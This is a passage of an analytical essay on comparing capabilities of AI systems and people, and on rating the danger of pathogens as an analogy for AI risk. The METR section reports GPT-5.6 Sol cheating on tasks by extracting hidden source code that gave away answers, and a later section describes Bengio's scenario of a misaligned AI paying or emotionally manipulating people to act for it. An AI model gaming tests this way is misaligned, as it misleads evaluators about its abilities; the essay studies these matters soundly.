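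The post describes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. The author counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent one, since Anthropic's concentration on programming didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics.

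If abilities rise together for deep reasons, an unusual system's high score on familiar tests would be good evidence about abilities that nobody has tested, but if the pattern is contingent, the score would be evidence only about the abilities that developers had worked on.

### Weaknesses that a factor can't reveal

Hendrycks and colleagues found a very uneven profile for GPT-5, with full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage. This doesn't contradict the strong general factor among language models. GPT-4 also scored zero for memory storage, and if every model does, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with other scores or affect the factor, however serious the weakness is. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* makes a related criticism of popular benchmarks. It takes the large first factor as evidence that many of them measure the same thing, and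 it introduces tests of more basic mental abilities to fill the gap.

Newer models still have uneven abilities. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a programming benchmark, by 69.9 to 61.2 per cent, while Gemini led on a benchmark of business tasks, by 53.9 to 51.4. Their overall ranking on these two results depends on how each is weighted, and Gemini would rank higher only if the business tasks counted for more than about 78 per cent of the total.

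Abilities that rise together can also rise at very different speeds. Between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, the programming score rose by 13.6 percentage points, while the score for controlling a simulated robot rose by 37.3 points, from 27.6 to 64.9 per cent.

### Why a factor within each group doesn't rank one group against the other

People have a general factor, and language models seem to have one too, but this doesn't show that both can be placed on the same scale. In the invented scores below, the two tests correlate perfectly among the people and among the machines.

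| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Person 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Machine 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Machine 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Machine 3 | 8 | 4 |

Any positive weighting of the two tests ranks the three people in the same order, and the same is true of the three machines. But across all six, the correlation between the tests is −0.71. Every machine beats every person on Test A and loses to every person on Test B. All the machines therefore rank above all the people if Test A counts for more than three-quarters of the total, and below them if Test B does.

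In some comparisons, people without scientific training have solved certain visual puzzles almost perfectly while doing little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, and many language models have done the reverse.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* explains that a general factor describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one member's abilities are. The paper adds that the standard statistical models for estimating ability from test results give estimates relative to the population tested, so estimates from two populations aren't properly comparable, even if both took the same tests.

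In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index. This supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning that a language model with high scores may lack the abilities that usually accompany them in people.

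## Whether unlike systems can be given the same test

A low score can mislead as much as a high one. Babies drop their favourite toys as though they had no idea that things fall. But when psychologists put on a puppet show in which some objects rest on a surface and others float in mid-air, babies look longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. They seem to know about gravity already, and to drop toys because they can't control their hands well.

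### What a system knows and what it does

Psychologists distinguish a system's competence, which is what it knows, from its performance, which is what it does when tested. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers who compare people with machines have neglected this distinction, although those who study infants and animals rely on it. For example, chimpanzees raised around English speakers don't learn to speak, but that may be only because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases, which is more than chimpanzees manage in speech, but he knew far fewer signs than children with similar experience and never learned the grammar. Firestone suggests that this result lets us be more confident that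 chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Machines may need similar allowances. Researchers have made pictures that look like noise to people but that an image classifier labels "armadillo". A person can answer that the picture is noise, but a classifier often has to choose from a fixed list of labels. They may also take in different information from the same picture, because human vision is sharp only at the centre, while a program may receive every part of the image in equal detail.

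Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Researchers can put the machine under human limits, put people under the machine's limits (for instance, by making them choose from a classifier's list of labels), or give each a version of the task that suits it. In most of the cases he reviews, a fairer comparison turned an apparent difference into a similarity.

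Someone still has to decide which limits are superficial, because a limit that merely obscures an ability in one comparison can be part of the ability being measured in another. English speakers lose track of a sentence with too many clauses nested inside one another, and linguists attribute this to limited working memory, not ignorance of grammar. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, count working memory as part of general intelligence and give it a tenth of the total score in their profile.

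### Why IQ tests fail for machines

The simplest way to give people and machines the same test would be to give machines an IQ test. The psychologist Douglas Detterman recommended this after IBM's program Watson beat champion players at a television quiz. He thought human-level tests were needed to assess human-level intelligence.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo argue in *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) that a program can do well on IQ tests without being intelligent. In 2003, Dowe and Sanghi wrote a very small program that scored fairly well on many IQ tests. Nobody would expect it to have the other abilities that people with such scores usually have.

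Adding questions that today's programs can't answer would help only until programmers caught up. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites have used to tell people from programs. CAPTCHAs worked because programs of the time read distorted letters badly, not because reading them takes much intelligence.

### One task with many interfaces

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo would instead define a task mathematically, then find a suitable way to present it to each subject. They call this a universal test. One of their examples is Kate Allatt, who had locked-in syndrome. People assumed she was in a vegetative state until they realised she could spell out words by blinking. She would have scored zero on a test that accepted only speech.

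The interface must not add information about the task or hide any. In the strict mathematical sense, an interface that displayed a sudoku's solution beside the puzzle would add no information, because the puzzle already determines the solution. But it would leave nothing to solve. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo recognise that translating a task can itself require computation, and that the rule therefore needs further limits.

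The test also adapts to the subject. In the version that Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had proposed earlier, it starts with very simple tasks at a very fast pace. It slows down if the subject does badly and gets harder if the subject does well. The result depends on how complex and how fast the tasks became, whereas universal intelligence averages over all environments. The 2013 paper generalises the idea by giving each subject its highest score under any combination of timing and resolution:

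universal score = max over all configurations (score in that configuration, given unlimited testing time)

Suppose a person and a program take the same test of mental arithmetic at three speeds.

| Time each sum stays on screen | Person | Program |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a second | 5% | 90% |
| One second | 70% | 90% |
| One minute | 95% | 90% |

The person's universal score is 95 and the program's is 90. These are the right scores to compare if speed isn't part of the ability. If it is, the program may rank higher, and further testing would not settle whether to include speed.

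Testers can never be sure that they have found a subject's best configuration. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo write that the search may take decades with animals. Every score is therefore a minimum, and a subject whose best known score is 70 may be better than one whose best known score is 80. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise said that its results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed only minimum capabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into the institute's simulated company network in all twelve attempts, although the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to do so.

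### The prototype and its strange result

Researchers on the project built a prototype and gave the same exercises to people and to programs that learned from rewards by trial and error. The exercises were strings of characters, but people could see them as pictures. Even so, the people did not clearly do better than the programs.

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo mention several possible reasons. The prototype didn't adapt to its subjects, its patterns were simple, and it included no social behaviour. They conclude that it was still a universal test but did not measure intelligence properly. This is reasonable, but it relies on already knowing that people are more intelligent than simple learning programs. We don't have an agreed ranking of people and advanced language models to check the test against.

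If subjects take different tests, the tests may also not measure the same ability. A blind person may take an oral test and a deaf person a written one, and psychologists assume that the two tests measure the same ability. They can check this by giving both tests to people who can see and hear. There may be no such check for the tests given to a dolphin and a computer program. Even within one kind of animal, two tests meant to measure the same ability can give conflicting results, as the self-control tests did for parrots. Defining the task first avoids some of these problems, but someone still has to choose which tasks make up the ability.

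### Two scores for one model on the same day

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes close to giving people and machines the same test. It consists of 135 small puzzle games. Nobody tells the players the rules or the goal, so they have to find out by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, sets out the scoring. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and a system takes a actions, then

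level score = (h ÷ a)²

up to a limit of 115 per cent. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent. ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so a machine can think for as long as it likes between moves.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model on the same set of games. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness, in which it has to write down any information it will use later. It scored 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories, as OpenAI intended.

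The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its best score in the first. TNW also corrects its own published comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, because the lower score came from the Standard harness.

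OpenAI had objected in July to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 per cent with this harness and 38.3 per cent with OpenAI's settings. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but human players could remember their reasoning between moves. They had no scratch pad, though, while the Standard harness lets a model keep notes, so neither harness puts a model in quite the same position as a person.

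A harness can also solve too much of the test for the model. ARC Prize made one that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human players' actions. Less blatantly, designers who have seen some of the games can build in a strategy. On a variant of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent with no harness and 97.1 per cent with a specially built one, but on another game it scored 0.0 per cent both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that such scores partly measure the intelligence of the people who built the harness. The rule about interfaces supports treating a built-in strategy differently from a model's own earlier thoughts, because only the strategy adds information about the games.

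Researchers also disagree about whether models can perceive the games properly. People see pictures, while the models in OpenAI's experiment received each screen as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines the scores. In one run its agent completed 143 of the 183 public levels, typically with 23 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline, yet it scored only 59.4 per cent overall. *ARC-AGI-3* had concluded that perception was not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 did so well on one game in the text format. But that result doesn't show that the model could also read the game on which it scored zero twice.

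TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian report from November, reports a perfect score for the newer model. Once two models score 100 per cent, their scores can't show which is better at the games.

### How to count cheating

METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted cheating attempts.

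| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The first of the three numbers comes from METR's standard method, but METR didn't consider any of them robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model. The estimate of over 270 hours can't place Sol above Mythos, because METR's tasks aren't reliable at that length.

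A pupil who copies an answer might have been able to work it out, so counting every copied answer as a failure may underestimate the pupil. Excluding copied answers instead left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR thinks the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so better instructions and better-hidden answers might solve much of the problem. But someone who wants to know how well a system reaches its goals by any means could count finding the hidden code as a success.

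The difficulty persists with newer models. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Which people to compare with

ARC Prize changed the human baseline for ARC-AGI-3 within weeks of releasing the benchmark. The baseline was at first the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder explained. In April 2026, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced this with the median player on each level, partly because one lucky run could set too strict a standard. The change raised scores by only about half a point.

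This median player is better than the typical person who tried the game, because each level's baseline counts only the people who completed it. ARC Prize recorded 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and only 145, or 42 per cent, reached the end. In one game, 2 of 12 people finished. ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. That standard is closer to a baseline for a team that gives each game to whoever can solve it.

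OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. The agent that scored 59.4 per cent on them beat that estimate but fell well short of 100 per cent, the score for matching the median finisher on every level. Whether it played "better than humans" depends on whether we compare it with the average tester or the median finisher.

Comparing a machine with human experts doesn't guarantee a high standard. Collins (2024), in *The human benchmark is typically unimpressive*, discusses a study that compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions with answers that physicians had posted on Reddit. Raters judged 78 per cent of the chatbot's answers good or very good, against 22 per cent of the physicians'. But doctors may take less care when answering strangers on a forum than when treating patients, so this is weak evidence about what doctors can do. *The Comparative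 Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against what it calls "anthropofabulation", the opposite mistake of scoring machines or animals against an inflated idea of human competence.

Human baselines vary even within a single paper. *VISTA* (2026), which tests a harness that lets models see games as images, uses four benchmarks, each with a different kind of human baseline.

| Benchmark | People tested | Human reference |
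|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 members of the public | Median of those who completed each level |
| GameWorld | 2 computer science graduate students | The less experienced of the two |
| AI GameStore | 106 people recruited online | Median of those who played each game |
| Baby Vision | 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree | Average accuracy |

A model that reached "human level" on all four would have matched four different groups of people.

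Tools complicate the comparison further. In another harness, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes and another to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers had none. A person who could program might do better with the same tools. Hernández-Orallo argues on the Cambridge Blog that "human-level" is becoming harder to interpret as people use more technology and work in groups with AI systems.

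The result can also depend on which resource we count. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used about half as many actions per level as the human baseline. But its best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

### What better tests could settle

Better tests could remove many of these difficulties. Testers could make cheating harder, replace games that have become too easy, and recruit more people. They could also report which harness was used for every score, as ARC Prize now plans to do.

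We already know how GPT-6 Astra scored in both harnesses, and no further test could show that either score is the real one. To settle what we are comparing, we have to decide whether "Astra" means the model with or without access to its earlier reasoning, whether speed is part of the ability, and whether "humans" means the average person, an expert, or a team with computers.

Some comparisons are still determinate. The rule about weightings can be extended to test conditions, so that one system is determinately better at a task if it does better under every condition someone could reasonably choose. Astra seems to meet this standard against GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7 and Sol scores 7.8. When both models keep their earlier reasoning, Astra scores 99.9, while Sol scored only 38.3 even on the easier public games.

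The harness does change how Astra compares with people. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96 per cent of levels. In the Standard harness, it scored 62.7 per cent, well below the score for matching the median finisher on every level.

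## How dangerous pathogens are rated

Health authorities use the same set of danger classes for viruses, bacteria, fungi and parasitic worms, although these pathogens differ greatly in structure. A virus has no cells and can copy itself only inside the cells of another organism. A bacterium is a single cell, and a fungus has cells more like ours than like a bacterium's.

### Four hazard groups

In the UK, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens sorts microbes into four hazard groups. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, publishes the results. St George's, University of London's *Biological hazard groups* says the committee based its criteria on those of the World Health Organization (WHO), which called its own classes risk groups. The committee considers how likely a microbe is to cause disease in people, how likely it is to spread to the community,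 and whether there is a vaccine or treatment. HSE's *The Approved List of biological agents* (2026) defines the groups roughly as follows.

| Group | Disease in humans | Spread to the community | Vaccine or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2 | Possible | Unlikely | Usually available |
| 3 | Possible and severe | Possible | Usually available |
| 4 | Severe | Likely | Usually unavailable |

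These criteria concern what happens to people, so the committee can apply them to a virus and a fungus without comparing how the two work. They are also fairly specific about whose harm counts. The committee excludes harm to animals, which separate rules cover, and the extra risk to people who are unusually susceptible, for example because of pregnancy, medication or an existing disease.

A microbe that rates higher on one of the three criteria doesn't always rate higher on the others. The bacterium that causes anthrax is in Group 3, which is defined partly by the possibility of spread to the community, although anthrax doesn't pass from person to person. The committee evidently has to judge which group fits best overall. If a laboratory can't decide between two groups for an unlisted microbe, HSE tells it to choose the higher one. This is a sensible way to protect workers, but a high rating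 may therefore reflect caution as well as evidence.

A microbe's group can also change even if the microbe doesn't. In 2023 HSE reclassified three viruses after new advice about the available vaccines. HSE put SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, in Group 3 in the 2021 edition of its list and moved it to Group 2 in the 2026 edition.

### Rating the task as well as the microbe

In 2020 WHO dropped fixed risk groups for microbes and the matching safety levels for laboratories from its laboratory safety manual. The Autonomous University of Barcelona's biosafety office reported the change in *The 4th edition of the WHO Laboratory Biosafety Manual has been published* (2021).

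WHO objected that people had treated a microbe's risk group as if it determined the precautions a laboratory needed. It says laboratories should consider the whole context of the planned work, including the procedures, the concentration of the microbe, and the competence of the staff. WHO gives the example of COVID-19, where running a rapid test and growing the virus involve the same microbe but very different work. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* recommends assessing risks case by case, partly so that laboratories with limited resources don't spend them on unnecessary precautions.

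The UK has kept its hazard groups, but HSE also requires employers to assess the particular work, and it allows lighter precautions for some Group 3 microbes that don't normally infect people through the air. The UK's approach is therefore closer to WHO's than it looks. A hazard group is a rough rating of how dangerous a microbe is to a typical worker, while WHO's approach assesses how dangerous a particular task is in a particular laboratory.

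### Scoring influenza viruses

Four groups are too coarse for deciding which of two influenza viruses should get a vaccine first. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) therefore developed the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for influenza viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk* (Trock, Burke and Cox, 2015) explains that the tool gives each virus two scores. One is for emergence, the risk that the virus will start to spread steadily from person to person, and the other is for impact, the risk that it would seriously affect public health if it did.

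Experts score the virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements, such as the severity of the disease, existing immunity in the population and the human infections seen so far. The weights come from experts too, but indirectly. A panel of 29 ranked the elements by importance, once for each question, and a formula turned the ranks into weights. The element in place k gets

weight = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/10) ÷ 10

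First place therefore counts for 0.293 of the total and second place for 0.193. Severity comes first for impact but only ninth for emergence.

| Virus | Emergence | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| H5N1, a bird flu virus | 5.18 | 6.60 |
| H3N2 variant, caught mostly from pigs | 6.55 | 5.42 |
| H1N1 from a North American duck | 2.28 | 2.38 |

The first two viruses change places between the two questions, even though each virus keeps the same ten scores. H5N1 scores higher on four elements and the H3N2 variant on six, so their order depends on the weights. Both score higher than the duck virus on all ten elements, so they rank above it whatever the weights.

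New information about people can also change a virus's scores. Officials had confirmed 12 human cases of the H3N2 variant when experts first scored it and 321 when experts scored it again. Yet its emergence score fell to 6.1 and its impact score to 4.5, mainly because blood tests had shown that many adults already had antibodies that reacted to it.

Missing information can have a large effect too. When experts first assessed another virus, H7N9, in April 2013, nobody yet had results on how easily it spread between laboratory animals. The experts gave it 1 out of 10 for that element, treating a lack of evidence as evidence of low risk. A month later, preliminary results raised this to 7, and the overall emergence score rose from 5.2 to 6.2.

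The tool's scores are hard to check against what later happens. CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* says that the tool can't predict the next pandemic and isn't meant to. The duck virus scored low, as the experts expected, but that shows only that the scores agree with expert opinion in an easy case. Testing the emergence scores properly would require many viruses that later caused pandemics and many that didn't, and influenza pandemics are rare. Trock and colleagues also warn that the scores may look more precise than they are.

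Readers can easily mistake a rating of future risk for one of present danger. In 2024 the tool rated the H5N1 virus then spreading among American cattle as a moderate pandemic risk, but ESWI's *Results of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool* reports that the risk to the general public at the time was low.

### Ranking viruses from wild animals

SpillOver, a public website, ranks a much more varied set of viruses by the risk that they will pass from wild animals to people and then spread. *Ranking the risk of animal-to-human spillover for newly discovered viruses* (Grange, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) uses 31 factors concerning the virus, its animal hosts, their environment and human behaviour.

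A panel of 65 experts rated each factor's influence from 0 to 3. They also rated their own expertise, and a self-declared master's opinion counted sixteen times as much as a novice's. Each virus then got a level from 0 to 5 on each factor, and its score is the sum of

influence × level ÷ 3

over all the factors. Livestock density has an influence of 2.175, for example, so a virus found in an area with a high density (level 5) gets about 3.6 points for it. Lassa virus came first of 887 viruses with 91.18 points, followed by SARS-CoV-2 with 87.14 and Ebola virus with 87.00.

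If nobody knows a virus's level on a factor, it generally gets 2.5, the middle of the scale. If researchers have found the virus in several places, its level comes from the place with the highest risk. Finding it in another place can therefore raise its level but never lower it, so well-studied viruses probably tend to get higher levels.

Grange and colleagues said the results validated their method because the top 12 viruses were already known to infect people. But Budeski and Lipsitch (2025), in *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, noticed that eight of the 31 factors depend partly or wholly on what happened after a virus reached people. A virus therefore scores higher for having infected people, and its high score then appears to confirm the method.

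They removed those eight factors and measured how well the remaining score separated human viruses from the rest. Their measure is the chance that a randomly chosen human virus scores higher than a randomly chosen non-human one, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. It fell from 0.94 to 0.73. Nine of the top ten viruses also changed, and only SARS-CoV-2 kept a place, dropping from first to seventh. (It had risen to first since 2021, as researchers learned more about it.)

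A score of 0.73 is still better than chance, but even this may overstate the tool's accuracy. Two of the remaining factors that best separated the groups were the number of host species and the virus's geographical range in animals. Researchers may know of more hosts and places for human viruses because they have looked harder for them. As a better test, Budeski and Lipsitch suggest reconstructing what people knew at various times in the past and checking whether the viruses that later reached humans already had high scores. They admit that this could be difficult.

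It may also be a mistake to combine a virus's risk of reaching people with its risk of spreading among them. In *Host jumps need not be common just because spillover is* (2026), Yuksel and Mideo discuss a mathematical model by Simony and Kennedy, in which viruses that infect people more often are not necessarily more likely to start a pandemic. Each infection gives the virus a chance to establish itself in humans, but a long run of failures is evidence that it can't. This suggests that how long a virus has been infecting people deserves more attention, since there has been less time to gather such evidence about a virus that started recently.

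To apply this to a real virus, we have to decide what counts as the same virus. Yuksel and Mideo ask whether the failure of one H5N1 lineage to establish itself in people should reassure us about a related lineage that appeared later. The answer depends on how much the two lineages differ.

### Virulence depends on the host

Infectious disease researchers Arturo Casadevall and Liise-anne Pirofski argue that virulence, a microbe's capacity to cause damage, depends on the host as well as the microbe. In their damage-response framework, disease occurs when the interaction between a microbe and its host does enough damage to upset the host's normal functioning.

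*Manipulation of host response and trajectory of parasite survival* explains that one older tradition treated virulence as a stable property of the microbe, while another attributed disease mainly to weak defences in the host. The AIDS pandemic made both views hard to defend, because microbes that doctors had considered harmless killed people whose immune systems HIV had damaged. *mGem* cites *Candida albicans*, a common fungus that usually lives on people without hurting them. It became a serious threat to patients from the 1970s, partly because more of them were given intravenous tubes, chemotherapy and steroids.

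A pathogen's rating also depends on the host's species. *Microbial Virulence as an Emergent Property* (Casadevall, Fang and Pirofski, 2011) mentions a fungus that researchers blame for the extinction of dozens of amphibian species. Those extinctions wouldn't raise the fungus's hazard group under the UK system.

The microbe still matters. Microbes that can disrupt a host's defences tend to cause disease in smaller doses. We can also compare how virulent two microbes are in the same host, but the answer may be different in another host.

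### A formula for pathogenic potential

A traditional way to compare microbes is by the dose that kills half the infected animals. This is of little use when a microbe makes its hosts ill but rarely kills them. Casadevall (2017), in *The Pathogenic Potential of a Microbe*, proposed a formula that counts both illness and death:

PP = (Fs ÷ I) × 10^M

Fs is the share of infected hosts that develop symptoms, I is the number of microbes in the infecting dose, and M is the share that die. PP is 10, the maximum, if a single microbe is enough to sicken and kill every host, and zero if no host falls ill.

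Suppose microbes A and B have the following effects on three groups of people. All the figures are invented.

| Host | Microbe | Dose | Fall ill | Die | PP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy adults | A | 100 | 50% | 0% | 0.005 |
| | B | 10,000 | 50% | 0% | 0.00005 |
| Adults with weakened immunity | A | 100 | 80% | 10% | 0.010 |
| | B | 50 | 80% | 50% | 0.051 |
| Healthy adults vaccinated against A | A | 1,000,000 | 50% | 0% | 0.0000005 |
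| | B | 10,000 | 50% | 0% | 0.00005 |

For microbe B in people with weakened immunity, the calculation is (0.8 ÷ 50) × 10^0.5 = 0.016 × 3.16, or about 0.051. The ranking of the same two microbes therefore depends on the host. A has a hundred times the potential of B in healthy adults, but B has about five times the potential of A in adults with weakened immunity. B also ranks higher than A in people vaccinated against A.

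Casadevall concludes that no sharp line separates microbes that cause disease from those that don't, because almost any microbe can make some hosts ill at a large enough dose. For example, a researcher who swallowed a trillion cells of *Candida albicans* briefly had a fever, shivering and a severe headache.

The formula also depends on how we compare different harms. In *Expanding the Pathogenic Potential Concept To Incorporate Fulminancy, Time, and Virulence Factors* (2022), Casadevall imagines two microbes, each with a dose of 1,000. One makes 90 per cent of people ill and kills 1 per cent, while the other makes 50 per cent ill and kills 10 per cent. The first gets the higher score, about 0.00092 against 0.00063, although the second kills ten times as many people. If the first causes only colds, most people would think the ranking is wrong. But if it causes dementia, which some people consider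 worse than death, they may accept the ranking.

The number 10 in the formula is a choice about how much weight to give deaths. Replacing it with 1,000 would put the second microbe slightly ahead, at 0.00100 against 0.00096. Casadevall says people should interpret the scores with judgement and invites researchers to modify the formula. He also assumed that illness rises in proportion to the dose, which may not be true.

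The basic formula leaves out speed and spread. Two microbes that kill every host at the same dose get the same score even if one takes 7 days and the other 28. Casadevall accounts for speed by dividing the score by the time, so the faster microbe scores four times as high. To measure the threat to a population, he multiplies the score by a number from 1 to 100 for how easily the disease passes between hosts. A microbe that is very dangerous to the person it infects could then rank below a milder one that infects many more people.

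### Victim, harm and conditions

Ratings like these are possible because each specifies a victim, a harm and the conditions of exposure. The UK's hazard groups concern infection in people of ordinary susceptibility. The CDC's tool rates the risks of emergence and impact separately, and its impact question assumes the virus is already spreading between people. Casadevall's formula requires a particular host and dose, and WHO also considers the details of the work.

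Comparing two microbes may still require weights, as it does for the two influenza viruses, and some of the facts may be missing. But we can compare the danger of a virus and a fungus by their effects on the same victim, without first finding a property that both have to some degree.

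## What the pathogen analogy shows about rating AI systems

Several writers have drawn conclusions about AI from pathogens. Some of these conclusions are sound and others aren't, depending on whether the reason something is true of pathogens also applies to AI systems.

### Bartha's test

The philosopher Paul Bartha developed a test for arguments by analogy. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *By Parallel Reasoning*, such an argument starts from a source, where we know that some property holds, and concludes that a similar property plausibly holds in a target. The arguer must identify the features of the source that are connected with the property, and the connection must be one that could hold elsewhere. The arguer must then separate the critical features, which the target must share, from those that make no difference.

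The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes how engineers can predict the stresses in a twisted structure by building a model with flowing fluid. This works because similar equations govern both. The equations are the critical feature, so it doesn't matter that a steel beam is solid and the model is fluid. But if the beam twists so far that it stays bent, those equations no longer describe it, and the model predicts its stresses poorly.

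John Norton, another philosopher, thinks we should stop searching for a general template for analogies. Bartha (2020) reports in *Norton's material theory of analogy* that Norton holds that each good analogy depends on a particular fact about the two cases. For the arguments about pathogens, both views require us to say what connects a microbe with an AI system.

### Danger without superior intelligence

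The simplest argument from pathogens has two premises:

1. Some pathogens have killed millions of people.
2. No pathogen is more intelligent than people.
3. Therefore, something can be very dangerous to people without being more intelligent than they are.

This argument succeeds without an analogy, because one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that only a superior intelligence could do us great harm. Someone who counts a viral lineage as a powerful optimizer might dispute the second premise, but a forest fire or an asteroid would also be a counterexample.

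Unlike a fire, a pathogen can manipulate its victims. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives the example of rabies, a simple virus that has evolved to do this to the mammals it infects. So even manipulating a cleverer creature doesn't require intelligence.

The conclusion doesn't yet establish anything about AI. Rabies can manipulate a dog because natural selection shaped the virus over many generations in mammals, and no language model has such a history. To show that an AI system of modest intelligence could be very dangerous, we need to describe how it would cause the harm.

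The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio does this in a Q&A on catastrophic risks. He writes that an AI system wouldn't have to be better than us at everything, since "even the least intelligent entity, a virus, could destroy humanity". He then describes a different route for AI. A system good at language but bad at robotics could form emotional bonds with people or pay them to act for it, and criminals might do the work without knowing that their employer was a machine. His conclusion about AI depends on how plausible this route is.

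The claim that a virus could destroy humanity also goes beyond the first premise. No pathogen has come close to killing everyone. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, though the fungus that attacks amphibians may be an exception.

Bengio's definitions at least partly separate intelligence from danger. He calls an AI system superhuman if it outperforms people on a vast array of tasks. He calls a superhuman system superdangerous if it would seriously threaten humanity if it had harmful goals. The relevant skills include strategy, persuasion, hacking and inventing new technologies. A system could therefore be superhuman without being superdangerous if the tasks it was good at were harmless.

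He also proposes a rough calculation for polling experts:

risk = A × (1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)) × (1 − D)

A is the probability that within ten years a midsize company could afford to build a superhuman AI system. B is the probability that someone would then tell such a system to do something catastrophic, and C is the probability that someone's instructions would make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. D is the probability that existing defences would protect us. If B is 0.6, C is 0.5 and the two are independent, the probability that at least one happens is 0.8. If A is 0.5 and D is 0.8, the risk is then 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 8 per cent.

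This formula counts only catastrophes that start with a superhuman system. If a less capable system could also cause one, as Bengio's virus example suggests, the formula leaves out part of the risk.

Alexander Kruel's interviews with AI researchers, published between 2011 and 2013, had a similar gap. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists his latest set of questions. Kruel asked when AI would be roughly as good as people, "or better, perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which sensibly allows for uneven abilities. But his question about the likelihood of AI causing human extinction covered only AI that could modify itself, so researchers who feared a simpler system had no question that covered that fear.

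### Why the power to defeat people isn't intelligence

It is tempting to avoid the difficulties of measuring intelligence by asking who would win. An AI system would then be more intelligent than humans once it could defeat them. Smallpox is a counterexample:

1. Suppose that "more intelligent than humans" means "able to defeat humans".
2. Smallpox defeated some human populations.
3. Smallpox was therefore more intelligent than those people.
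4. But smallpox was not more intelligent than anyone.
5. Therefore, "more intelligent than humans" does not mean "able to defeat humans".

Smallpox killed a large share of many Indigenous populations after Europeans brought it to the Americas, so the second premise is true in any ordinary sense of "defeated".

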